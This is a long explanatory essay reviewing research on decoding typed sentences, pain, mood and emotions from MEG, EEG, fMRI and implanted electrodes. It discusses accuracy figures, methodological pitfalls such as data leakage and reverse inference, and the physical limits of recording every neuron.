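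They scored it by character error rate, which is the number of letters you would have to change, delete or add to correct the output, divided by the length of the sentence. Nine mistakes in a 31-character sentence give 29%. The error rate averaged 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG, and the best MEG volunteer reached 19%. Dolan, in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery*, reports averages of 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026.

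Some of that accuracy comes from context beyond the brain signal around a single keystroke. Dolan gives the published MEG error rate as 49% when the decoder used each half-second of brain signal alone, 36% when it also used the rest of the sentence, and 29% when a language model then corrected the result towards likely Spanish. One volunteer who meant to type "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" hit ten wrong keys, each just to the left of the right one, and the system still produced the intended sentence.

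The decoder seems to rely mainly on signals that control the fingers. When it predicted the wrong letter, that letter tended to be near the correct one on the keyboard, with a correlation of .73 between how close two keys were and how often the decoder confused them. If it worked from the meaning of the sentence, there would be no reason for its errors to fall on neighbouring keys.

Its successor, Brain2Qwerty v2, no longer needs the time of each keystroke. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of about 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate, which counts wrong words instead of wrong letters, was 39%. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data should improve accuracy by roughly the same amount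 as long as the trend lasts.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes v2 as capable of decoding sentences in real time, but The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that it cannot do this yet.

The Decoder also reports that without a language model, v2 gets 55% of words and 28% of characters wrong. With one, it gets fewer words wrong (39%) but more characters (31%), because the language model tends to produce a fluent sentence even when the brain signal is too weak to support it. For one volunteer, it turned "cars are not allowed on this road" into "had she not fallen down the stairs".

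A decoder of feelings could fail in the same way. If it was also given information about the situation, such as the insulting email, it could predict anger from how often such situations make people angry, while hardly using the brain signal. Its accuracy alone would not reveal this.

In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found that an influential method for decoding the words people hear could reach high accuracy without using brain activity. The method, from *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025), cuts a three-second piece of the recording at the start of each word and analyses all the pieces of a sentence together. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so a neural network can work out the time between the starts of words, and thus roughly how long each word lasted. This helps it guess the words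 because some, such as "the", are usually shorter than most others.

When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG recording with artificial signals that contained no brain activity, the method still identified 22.0% of words correctly, averaged over the 50 most frequent words, compared with 22.3% for the real recording. When they made the network decode each word separately, accuracy fell to 9.5% on the real recording, compared with 5.8% on artificial signals. The MEG signal therefore contained some information about words, but much less than the original score suggested. Because this shortcut depends on decoding words together, it can't explain how the original Brain2Qwerty got about half the characters right when it analysed each half-second piece on its own.

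Typing is an unusually good task for a decoder because the keyboard records exactly which key a person pressed and when, and the researchers know which key they should have pressed. In the 2025 experiment, the MEG volunteers produced about 9,000 labelled keystrokes per hour. Rating their feelings every two minutes, as the speakers in the unscripted monologues did, would have produced 30 labels per hour. Moving a slider continuously while re-watching a film gives many more ratings, but most add little because a feeling is usually much the same two seconds later.

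Labels for feelings are also harder to verify than labels for keystrokes. If the decoder outputs "K" and the keyboard recorded "L", the decoder is wrong. But if it outputs "angry" and the colleague says she was only concentrating, either the decoder or the colleague could be wrong. Irritation that has been building since breakfast also has no moment of onset like a keystroke's, so a researcher can't cut half a second of recording around it.

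## Decoding feelings from brain scans

Everyday feelings seldom start at a clear moment, so researchers usually induce them in participants at a chosen time. They record brain activity while showing a frightening film or heating the skin of the forearm, then train a decoder to identify the induced state from the recording. Most of this research uses fMRI, which is slow, but that matters less when a feeling lasts a minute or two.

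### From a recording to a guess

At Duke University, Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar used film clips and instrumental music to evoke emotions. According to Duke Chronicle's *On the path towards mind reading* (2016), each volunteer completed about seven 15-minute runs, alternating between clips and ratings, and the researchers chose clips to evoke the same emotions in every viewer.

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 3 mm across, and measures the signal in each one every couple of seconds. Researchers can average a voxel's signal over a whole clip, which leaves one number per voxel. The simplest decoder multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

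score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

Here x₁ to xₙ are the voxel signals, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and c is a constant. Training means choosing weights that bring the scores close to people's ratings. To choose between emotions, a decoder can have one set of weights for each and pick the emotion with the highest score.

A scan has tens of thousands of voxels, while an experiment may yield only a few hundred averaged recordings. With more weights than recordings, a decoder can almost always be fitted to reproduce every rating exactly, even if the ratings are shuffled at random, so matching the training ratings doesn't show that it can predict new ones. Researchers therefore constrain the weights, for example by combining voxels whose signals rise and fall together, and test the decoder on recordings that were not used to train it.

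The difficulty of the test depends on how the new recordings differ from those used to train the decoder. In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) asked method actors to induce nine emotional states in themselves, including envy, lust and shame, while lying in the scanner. Their decoder performed well above chance when trained on the same actor's other trials, when trained only on other actors, and when tested on the same actor's emotions induced in a different way.

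The first of these tests is the easiest because the decoder was trained on other scans of the same brain. A new person's cortex folds differently. Researchers stretch each scan to fit a standard template, but matching spots can still end up a few millimetres apart. The strength of the fMRI signal also varies between people for reasons unrelated to feelings, so a threshold learned from Anna and Ben may be wrong for Carla, as it was with the wristband.

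A decoder may also fail when a feeling is induced in a new way. If every frightening trial in the training data was a film full of screams and dark corridors, the decoder may have learned how a brain responds to screams and darkness. It could then fail when the colleague opens a frightening letter from her bank. Testing it on new people wouldn't reveal this problem if they watched the same films.

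### A decoder for pain

Pain is easier to study than most feelings because researchers can produce it on demand and adjust its intensity. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues first heated the left forearms of 20 healthy volunteers for ten seconds at a time. They chose four temperatures for each person, one that felt warm and three that caused different levels of pain, and applied each one 12 times.

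The researchers averaged each person's scans for each level, then fitted weights within preselected brain areas to predict the ratings. They trained the decoder on 19 people and tested it on the twentieth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. The predictions were off by an average of 0.96 points on a nine-point scale and correlated with the ratings at .74.

The resulting weights are the neurologic pain signature, which Wager and colleagues then applied to new people without refitting. In the table, sensitivity is another name for reliability. A condition counts as painful if its score is above a threshold. The last column shows how often the signature gave the higher score to the more painful of two conditions in the same person.

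| Painful heat compared with | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Picking the more painful of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, original group | 20 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Warmth, new group and scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Warmth, third group | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Photograph of an ex-partner, third group | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |

The people in the third group had all recently gone through a break-up and still felt intensely rejected. They felt worse looking at a photograph of their ex-partner than at one of a friend, and the difference was about as large as that between painful heat and warmth. Yet the signature distinguished the ex-partner's photograph from the friend's only 56% of the time, which is no better than chance, so it isn't a general measure of feeling bad.

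These percentages describe averages over many trials. In the second group, the researchers averaged each person's painful trials (about 24) and warm trials (about 36) separately before scoring them. A single ten-second burst of pain would be harder to detect. Half of the conditions compared were painful, whereas most people are in pain much less than half the time. If the colleague were in pain 5% of the time and the second group's figures applied to her, a score above the threshold would mean pain 41% of the time. With the third group's figures for warmth, it would mean pain only 17% of the time.

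Picking the more painful of two conditions works without a threshold, so it avoids differences from person to person and scanner to scanner. But it requires a second scan of the same person for comparison.

In the last experiment, 21 people received remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, in two series of heat trials. In one series they knew they were getting the drug, and in the other the researchers told them they were not. At the drug's peak, the signature's response had fallen by 53%, equally in both series. *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system* later compared remifentanil with salt water and also found a drop, which was larger in people who reported more relief.

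### Pain reports, heat and placebos

The signature seems to measure more than heat. In the second group, it correlated more closely with reported pain (.73) than with temperature (.65), and among painful trials it still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for temperature. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* adds that it followed the time course of the pain more closely than that of the heat. These results don't entirely rule out heat as an explanation, because the signature's score was also higher for strong but harmless warmth than for mild warmth in every person tested.

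The signature is better at following one person's pain than at comparing people. Han and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, combined eight studies with 295 participants. They found a very large effect (d = 1.45) for predicting changes in one person's pain from trial to trial, but only a medium one (d = 0.49) for predicting which people reported more pain. *Pain-free resting-state functional brain connectivity predicts individual pain sensitivity* describes a separate decoder for differences in pain sensitivity between people. It uses how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests without pain. The decoder could help predict how much an injection will hurt someone, but not whether they are in pain now.

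Expectation changes pain reports far more than it changes the signature. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, pooled data from 603 people in 20 studies. Placebos lowered pain ratings by about 0.66 standard deviations and the signature's response by only 0.08. *Distinct Brain Systems* likewise reports that heat and people's efforts to regulate their own pain act through different brain systems.

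A placebo may mainly change what people say, or it may relieve pain through processes that the signature leaves out. In the second case, someone with a high score may really be hurting less. The signature can't be used to tell which is true, because its weights came from an experiment in which pain varied mostly because the heat did. Training on such data gives a decoder little information about pain that varies for other reasons.

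Wager and colleagues warned that a low score on their pain signature couldn't rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain, and that they had not validated it for patients.

### One region, many states

Inferring fear from activity in a single region, such as the amygdala, instead of using the weights is a reverse inference. Experiments usually show that a mental state activates a region, and a reverse inference concludes from the activity that the person is in that state. The psychologist Russell Poldrack objected to this reasoning in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). It has the same weakness as inferring anger from a scowl, because other mental states can produce the same activity.

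Poldrack's example was Broca's area, which researchers have long linked to language. He counted how often it was active in a database of experiments with and without language tasks. If there is initially a 50% chance that someone is doing a language task, seeing activity there raises that chance to only about 69%.

Brain regions associated with a particular feeling can also respond to other experiences. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* reports that touches and sounds produce fMRI and EEG responses very similar to those of painful heat when they grab attention equally. Even electrodes inside the insula, which researchers often associate with pain, picked up similar responses. In a film experiment reported in *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2025), the amygdala responded most consistently to amusement, joy and surprise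 on screen.

The pattern of activity within a brain region can distinguish feelings that produce the same average activity. Suppose pain raises activity by 3 units in the front half of a region and 1 unit in the back half, while rejection raises it by 1 unit in the front and 3 in the back. The average increase is 2 units in both cases, but a decoder that subtracts the back from the front gets +2 for pain and −2 for rejection.

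Wager and colleagues tested their brain signature for pain in three regions that were active during both pain and rejection. Based on the pattern within a single region, the signature distinguished pain from warmth or rejection 78% of the time on average, but it did little better than chance at distinguishing responses to an ex-partner from responses to a friend. Researchers have since used patterns of brain activity to decode wakefulness, attention and the content of dreams (reviewed in Kragel et al., 2018).

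Poldrack's objection applies to patterns too, though it is easier to answer. A pattern can be called specific only relative to the alternatives that someone has tested. The table above shows that the signature distinguishes pain from warmth and heartbreak, and in the original experiment it also distinguished pain from anticipating and remembering pain. Many other bodily discomforts that the colleague might have at her desk remain untested.

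### From pain to anger and awe

Emotions are harder to produce precisely than pain, and the decoders are correspondingly weaker. Kragel and LaBar's 2015 decoder chose among contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. According to Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, its accuracy tracked people's experience of the specific emotions independently of valence and arousal, with an average R² of .57. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.)

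Kragel and colleagues then applied the decoder to people who were resting in the scanner and reporting their emotional state every 30 seconds. Neuroscience News' *MRI Scanner Sees Emotions Flicker Across an Idle Mind* says that the decoder predicted these reports from the ten seconds of scanning before each one. It also detected anxiety at the start of the scans, when people first entered the noisy machine. This is better evidence than another test on film clips would be, because the decoder could not have been detecting a film's content instead of the person's feelings.

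Saarimäki and colleagues tried a similar transfer in 2016. They used films and imagined scenes to induce anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found patterns of brain activity common to both methods. *Classification of emotion categories based on functional connectivity patterns* describes a separate experiment in which 16 people listened to one-minute stories while a scanner recorded how activity in different brain regions varied together. A decoder tested across people beat chance for a neutral state and for all of the same six emotions except sadness.

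How researchers induce an emotion can greatly affect how accurately a decoder identifies it from a brain scan. *Semantic Space Organization of Fifteen Emotional States Decoded from Task fMRI Data* reports accuracies of 37.2% for film clips and 16.0% for written scenarios, where guessing among the 15 emotions would give 6.7%. Films may produce stronger feelings. They also contain more sights and sounds, and a decoder can use the brain's responses to these even if they are unrelated to feeling.

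*Brain States That Encode Perceived Emotion Are Reproducible* (Bush, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) compares two experiments done four years apart on the same scanner with almost the same methods. The brain's responses to emotional images were strongly correlated between the two experiments, but how accurately a decoder could classify those responses depended on the images.

The broadest test is by Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*. Five people watched 2,181 short silent videos, which other people had already rated for 34 emotions and for 14 broader dimensions such as valence and arousal. The decoders predicted the ratings of videos that they had not seen in training. In all five viewers, at least one brain region contained usable information about each of the 34 emotions except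 envy, contempt and guilt. However, the threshold for usable information was low. It required a correlation of just over .095 between the predicted and actual ratings, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

Decoding was more accurate when regions were combined. The researchers took the 34 decoded scores for each video and checked whether they were closer to that video's real ratings or to those of another video. The scores were closer to the right video's ratings 81.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Using the 14 dimensions instead gave 68.7%. An accuracy of 81.9% means that, on average, the ratings of about 395 of the other 2,180 videos fitted the decoded scores better than the right video's ratings did.

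Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the brain represents emotions more as categories than as combinations of valence, arousal and other dimensions. This challenges theories that build emotions out of such dimensions. It matters less for inferring what a viewer felt, because the decoders predicted other people's ratings.

### The film or the feeling

When everyone gets the same label for a film, a decoder can't learn from the labels how one viewer's feelings differed from another's. If Anna's fear during a clip is 7, Ben's is 1 and both are labelled with the average rating of 4, a decoder that outputs 4 for both gets a perfect score. The decoder might also have picked up signs of individual fear, but the score wouldn't show it.

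A viewer's brain also registers what the people on screen are feeling. Saarimäki and colleagues tried to separate this perceived emotion from what the viewer felt. They scanned 50 women watching 39 scenes from Hollywood films, nearly two hours in all. Another 16 women rated the scenes twice, once for the characters' emotions and once for their own.

The two sets of ratings correlated above .60 for 32 of 63 emotions, so a decoder that had only learned to detect fear in characters would often be right about whether a viewer was frightened. The ratings differed more for other emotions. Raters often saw guilt and fury in characters without feeling them, and felt pity or nostalgia that no character seemed to feel.

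The researchers then used the scanned women's average brain activity to predict ratings for scenes left out of the training. Among the 46 emotions that the raters had reported reliably, the predictions were better than chance for 70% when the emotion was perceived on screen and for 54% when the raters felt it themselves.

Brain activity still showed some sign of the feeling itself. Ratings of felt emotion explained activity better than ratings of perceived emotion did in parts of the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the precuneus, a region near the back of the brain's midline. *Inferior Frontal Gyrus Activation Underlies the Perception of Emotions* also links the precuneus to feeling. In that experiment, people in a scanner listened to music and judged what emotion it expressed and, in a separate task, what they themselves felt.

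Saarimäki and colleagues also checked whether sights and sounds could explain their results. They added measures of movement, loudness and how much of the screen was filled with things such as people, animals or buildings. Several regions that had responded to emotions still did, so they were unlikely to be responding simply to brightness or noise. They could still have been responding to the events in a scene, such as a chase, rather than to the viewer's feelings.

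A better test would show the same film to people who react to it differently. The pain experiment did something similar by predicting ratings after controlling for temperature. The film experiment could not do this because rating the scenes took 20 hours per person, so one group of women rated them and another group was scanned.

The same gap makes a surprising result hard to interpret. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a multimodal AI model judge 7.1 million times which of three emotional videos was the odd one out. They used these judgments to build a map of how similar the videos were, and it matched brain activity in Horikawa's five viewers better than a map based on human ratings did. Du and colleagues argue that rating scales misrepresent what people feel, and that the model's judgments come closer to how the brain organises emotion.

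That may be right, but the researchers built the human map by simulating odd-one-out choices from ratings by people outside the scanner. The model also received the videos as input, and its advantage extended to high-level visual areas, so part of the match could come from what the videos showed. Finding out whether the model's map reveals more about feelings than self-reports do would require the five viewers' reports of their own feelings.

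### A pattern that no single episode shows

Researchers sometimes call a successful decoder's pattern the "fingerprint" of an emotion. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2016) object to this reading of Saarimäki's 2016 experiment in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions*. They say that a pattern which separates anger from fear is a statistical summary of many varied episodes, and that the episodes of anger need not share it.

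A decoder can identify anger perfectly even if the pattern in its weights never occurs in an angry episode. Suppose three brain regions are each either active or quiet. In every angry episode exactly two are active, and each possible pair occurs in some episodes. In every calm episode exactly one is active. A decoder that counts the active regions and labels an episode angry when the count is above 1.5 will always be right. It weights the regions equally, so a map of its weights would show all three as active in anger. Yet no angry episode has all three active, and no region is active in every angry episode.

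*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* objects that researchers begin with categories such as anger and sadness and then choose the films or music that best separate them. If a decoder can tell typical cases of each emotion apart, that may be because the researchers left out the ambiguous ones.

Such a decoder can still be useful. Someone who only wants to know whether the colleague is angry doesn't need to care whether her anger has an essence, but does need the decoder to work on kinds of anger that weren't in its training data. If all anger shares a distinctive brain pattern, a decoder trained on people watching films that made them angry should also detect anger at an email. If the patterns vary from one episode to another, the decoder should work only on new episodes that happen to resemble the old ones.

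So far the results fall between these two predictions. Decoders trained on responses to films have worked to some degree on imagined scenes and on people resting in a scanner, which would be unexpected if the brain activity in these situations had nothing in common. But a constructionist would also expect a decoder to beat chance when emotions are evoked in a new way, if films and imagination evoke overlapping episodes. A decoder that worked almost as well on anger at work as on anger evoked by films would be much harder for a constructionist to explain.

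### EEG and the clip that gives away the answer

EEG is cheaper and more portable than fMRI, so a decoder that worked from scalp voltages would be easier to use outside the laboratory. *Implicit measurement of emotional experience and its dynamics* noted that nobody had conclusively found clear EEG markers of specific emotions, and instead looked for combinations of frequencies that would separate happy, sad, frightening and disgusting clips.

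Reported accuracies for EEG are hard to interpret because of data leakage, where information about the test answers gets into the training data. *A Large Finer-grained Affective Computing EEG Dataset* describes recordings of 123 people watching 28 video clips (12 positive, 12 negative and four neutral). In the within-person test, the decoder trained on 90% of the recording from each clip and labelled the remaining 10%, one second at a time.

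If a decoder is trained on parts of the same clips it is tested on, it can get the answer right just by identifying the clip, because each clip has one emotion label. It may not need the brain's response to the clip at all. EEG signals drift as electrodes shift and people tire, so segments recorded close together will resemble each other whatever was on the screen. One check is to give the clips random labels and train the decoder again. Any accuracy well above chance must then come from leakage between the training and test data, because the labels no longer have anything to do with emotion.

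The dataset also includes a test across people, in which the decoder trains on recordings from nine tenths of them and labels recordings from the rest. The decoder therefore can't benefit from having trained on the same person or on recordings made close in time to the test. But everyone watched the same clips, so it could still label the emotion by recognizing the typical brain response to a particular clip. A stricter test would leave out both people and clips, for example by training on nine positive and nine negative clips in 110 people and testing on the other three of each in the remaining 13.

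*Classifying Different Emotional States by Means of EEG-Based Functional Connectivity Patterns* addresses the objection that a decoder may be detecting which film someone is watching rather than what they feel. It argues that the same clip produced different emotions in different people. The negative clips, for instance, failed to produce the intended emotion in 29% of cases. The study also used two different films for each emotion, which is some evidence against the objection. The differences in people's reactions would have been stronger evidence if the researchers had tested the decoder on those who didn't feel the intended emotion. But they left those people out, so in the remaining data people always felt the emotion the film was meant to produce.

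Muscle activity interferes with EEG recordings as much as with MEG. A decoder could therefore score well on amusement by detecting signals from the muscles used to smile rather than from the brain. A camera can also detect smiles and costs less.

Larger models may help with differences between people. A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) describes brain foundation models as specialised versions built to predict things such as the firing of neurons. Such a model could learn how signals vary between people from large numbers of unlabelled recordings, and would then need fewer labelled examples from Carla. But if the labels used to adapt it come from 28 clips, a model that is better at finding structure in recordings may also be better at recognising those clips. If it scored higher on new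 people watching the same clips, we could not tell whether it had become better at decoding feelings or at recognising clips.

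## Sensors inside the brain, from electrodes to microscopic devices

Sensors outside the head pick up little from deep in the brain, and muscles in the face and scalp interfere with their recordings. Electrodes inside the brain record deep activity much better and with much less interference from muscles. Surgeons implant them for medical reasons, such as locating seizures or treating severe depression, and researchers can then ask the patients how they feel while the electrodes record.

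Neurons signal by firing spikes, which are voltage pulses about two milliseconds long. The electrodes in the experiments below are far larger than a neuron, so they record the local field potential, the combined voltage of many nearby neurons. A decoder usually receives this signal as a list of numbers, each giving the signal's strength in one frequency band at one electrode.

### Mood, chronic pain and depression

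*Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* (Sani, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studied seven people with epilepsy who had temporary electrodes in several parts of the brain. Over several days, each patient filled in a questionnaire, the Immediate Mood Scaler, about a dozen times on a tablet. The team needed more than three years to find seven suitable patients.

A dozen reports are very few for fitting weights to many signals, so the team's algorithm picked a small set of brain regions, compressed their signals into a few numbers describing the overall state, and related only those numbers to mood. For each patient, the researchers trained a separate decoder on all but one of the reports, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every report. They could predict reported mood in all seven patients. The chosen regions were consistently in the limbic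 system, a group of structures that researchers have long associated with emotion.

Predicting one left-out report can be easy if mood changes slowly. Suppose a patient's mood improves a little each day after surgery, while the signal from one electrode drifts upwards for unrelated reasons. A decoder could predict her report on day four from the reports on days three and five, because the signal on day four also falls between the other two. The best protection is a long recording in which mood rises and falls many times.

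*First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues, 2023) reports such recordings from four people with nerve pain that treatment had not relieved. The electrodes were in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. As they went about their lives, the patients rated their pain on a scale of 0 to 10, two to eight times a day for 78 to 184 days. Their pain followed a daily cycle, and in two patients it also rose and fell about every three days.

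The decoders were poor at predicting the exact rating. The share of variation they explained, R², was between −0.2 and 0.1, where a negative value means that guessing the patient's average every time would have been better. They were better at telling high pain from low pain, defined as above or below each patient's median. The usual score for this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen high-pain recording a higher score than a randomly chosen low-pain one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best decoders for the four patients scored 0.67, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.85.

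"Low" is relative here. The average pain rating was 7.8, so a patient's low-pain recordings could include many rated 7. The decoders were mostly distinguishing severe pain from slightly worse pain, which is probably harder than distinguishing severe pain from none.

The researchers also trained decoders on the first 70% of each patient's data and tested them on the rest. The AUC was close to 0.9 for three of the four patients, so a decoder may keep working for months without retraining. Performance also varied with the self-report measure. Two patients completed the McGill Pain Questionnaire as well, and decoders distinguished their high scores from their low ones with an AUC of 0.62 for one patient and 0.995 for the other.

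Researchers developed the pain signature described in the previous section by heating healthy people's arms. To find out whether chronic pain looks similar, Shirvalkar's team also applied heat to their patients' skin. They could decode the heat pain in only two of the four patients, only on the side of the body with chronic pain, and only from activity in the anterior cingulate. Decoding chronic pain depended more on the orbitofrontal cortex, and a decoder trained on chronic pain also worked for heat in just one patient. The heat tests had few trials, but they give some reason to doubt that a decoder trained on brief pain will recognise chronic pain.

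Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, built a decoder that worked across patients. Ten people with treatment-resistant depression received electrodes in the subcallosal cingulate, deep in the middle of the frontal lobes. The electrodes stimulated this region continuously, and after 24 weeks nine of the ten had improved substantially. The researchers briefly switched off the stimulation to make recordings, and obtained usable ones from six patients.

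Five of the six recovered in the typical way. The team trained a neural network to distinguish these patients' first four weeks of stimulation, when they were ill, from their last four, when they were well. It had an average AUC of 0.87 when tested on a patient whose data was not used in training.

All five patients were ill early and well late, so anything that changes steadily during months of stimulation could have separated the two periods, even if it was unrelated to depression. The best evidence against this explanation is the sixth patient, who did well at first and then relapsed. A decoder trained on the other five detected the relapse in week 12, five weeks before it appeared in the clinical ratings, and agreed with those ratings 75% of the time over the 24 weeks. This is encouraging, but it is only one patient, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards rather than predicting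 the relapse in advance.

The decoder learned to match scores on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which a clinician assigns after an interview. These scores are an observer's judgement, though they depend heavily on what the patient says. Depression lasts for weeks, and the team wanted a signal that wouldn't change with an ordinary bad day. They had not yet looked for signs of distress from moment to moment, so we can't use the decoder to tell whether a patient felt miserable on a particular afternoon.

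A rule linking brain activity to mood could easily be misleading. In all five typical patients, the strength of left-side brain activity at 13 to 20 cycles per second was below its pre-treatment level in the first month of stimulation and above it in the last. Earlier experiments with brief stimulation had also found a decrease. Someone who had concluded from those experiments that a decrease meant the treatment was working would have misread the patients' eventual recovery.

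| | Patients | Brain sites | Standard | Period | Result | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues | 7 | Several, mainly limbic | Self-reported mood | Several days | Predicted mood in all 7 | One per patient |
| Shirvalkar and colleagues | 4 | Anterior cingulate, orbitofrontal | Self-reported pain, 0–10 | 78–184 days | AUC 0.67–0.85, high or low | One per patient |
| Alagapan and colleagues | 6 of 10 | Subcallosal cingulate | Clinician's depression rating | 24 weeks | AUC 0.87, ill or well | Shared |

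The most useful signals differed among the four pain patients, although the orbitofrontal cortex on the side opposite the pain was informative in all of them. Alagapan's team may have found a decoder that worked across patients because they placed every electrode in the same brain target and looked for a large change over months. For faces, however, the team had to train the software separately for each patient. It then distinguished ill weeks from well ones in interview videos with an AUC of 0.95.

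### Recording where the electrodes happen to be

Surgeons place electrodes where patients medically need them, so researchers have to combine data from different patients to cover much of the brain. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* compared mood ratings with activity at 3,494 recording sites in 30 people, an average of about 116 each. The patients rated their mood on only a quarter of the trials. Caston, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of spatiotemporal dynamics of binary and graded tonic pain in humans*, similarly needed 20 patients to study 16 brain regions during painful heat.

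The implants that some people with epilepsy live with outside hospital cover even less of the brain. *Bioinformed idiographic symptom networks to identify neurobiological predictors of affective-state transitions* lists their drawbacks: they record from few regions, few people have them, and the results may not apply to anyone else.

Different teams have nonetheless linked mood to some of the same structures. In *An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*, Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues found a network whose activity correlated with patients' reports of their mood over days. The finding isn't fully independent of Sani's, because the neurosurgeon Edward Chang worked on both.

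*Left Insula and Right Middle Temporal Gyrus Dominate Cortical Network* (2025) looked for regions that distinguish between emotions with different levels of arousal. Its participants had first recognised five emotions with over 90% accuracy. According to the paper, coverage was again uneven, and the network it found may serve emotional processing in general.

The problem of labels also applies to implants. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* trained decoders on recordings from eight people with depression who looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures for one second each. As with the film clips in brain scanners, a decoder could succeed by recognising the kind of picture, even if a pleasant picture gave the patient no pleasure.

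### How many sensors a whole brain would need

To record from every neuron, researchers would need sensors throughout the brain. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) estimates the physical limits on such recording, using a mouse brain with about 75 million neurons as its main example. The paper calls its figures first approximations, and the human figures below extend them to a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres and 86 billion neurons.

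A sensor has to be very close to a neuron to detect its spikes. The voltage falls off roughly exponentially with distance, shrinking by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 28 micrometres. If a spike right beside the sensor is 100 times stronger than the background noise, it sinks to the level of the noise at a distance of

r = 28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres

This agrees with experiments, in which electrodes detected few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160. Improving the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold would extend the range only to about 190 micrometres.

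About 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of a point in a mouse's cortex, but a recording from a sensor there could not be used to distinguish them all, because their spikes look alike and often overlap. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that existing software could separate ten at best, and that the physical limit was around 100. At ten neurons per sensor, recording every neuron would take 7.5 million sensors in a mouse brain and 8.6 billion in a human brain.

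All of these sensors would have to fit without damaging the brain. As a first guess, the paper assumes they could take up 1% of the brain's volume, though it notes that the safe amount is unknown. In a human brain, 1% is 12 cubic centimetres. Divided among 8.6 billion sensors, that leaves each one a cube about 11 micrometres wide, roughly the size of a cell, which would have to hold the electrode, an amplifier, a power supply and a transmitter.

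Wires would have to be thinner still. Even in a mouse, 7.5 million wires running to the surface could each be only about 0.4 micrometres across if together they were to fill no more than 1% of the brain's volume. Factories can make structures that fine, but making millions of separate, insulated wires and getting them into a brain would be harder. A very thin wire buckles when pushed into tissue, so pulling it in might work better.

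Sensors could also travel through blood vessels, since every neuron is within about 200 micrometres of a capillary. Capillaries are about 8 micrometres wide on average, but some narrow to 3 or 4. A sensor that got stuck could block blood flow, and enough blocked capillaries would cause a stroke. Marblestone and colleagues also suggested that immune cells could carry tiny chips, since some can swallow objects 20 micrometres across and others can pass from the blood into the brain.

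Once in place, the sensors would have to stay harmless and keep working for years. The brain tends to form scar tissue around implants, which can degrade the signal. In the experiments that the paper reviews, electrodes with a recording site only at the tip lasted up to 18 months in monkeys, and probes with several sites along the shaft lasted up to four months in rats. The paper also cites an experiment in which a macaque received 704 electrodes, but these took up less than 0.01% of its brain, so we can infer little from it about the effects of filling a hundred times as much space.

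### Heat and power

Electronics give off heat, and the paper assumes that brain tissue can tolerate warming by about 2°C for some hours. Blood carries away roughly 0.038 watts per gram of tissue for every degree by which the tissue is warmer than the blood. A mouse brain weighing half a gram could therefore shed about 40 milliwatts, or 0.5 nanowatts for each neuron. (A nanowatt, nW, is a billionth of a watt.)

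A larger brain has more blood to cool it, so the mouse's limit of 40 milliwatts should be scaled up for humans. Scaling it by weight gives a human brain 96 watts, or about 1.1 nW for each of its 86 billion neurons and 11 nW for a sensor that serves ten. But 96 watts is more than six times the 15 watts the brain uses, and about as much heat as a whole human body produces at rest. The calculation also assumes that the blood arrives at its normal temperature, which it might not if the body had twice as much heat to get rid of.

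A more cautious limit would let the sensors produce only as much heat as the brain already does. Each one could then use about 1.7 nW. The table compares these allowances with figures from the paper.

| | Power per sensor or channel |
|---|---|
| Allowance if all sensors together use 15 watts | 1.7 nW |
| Allowance if they use 96 watts | 11 nW |
| Minimum for a simple low-noise amplifier | 60 nW |
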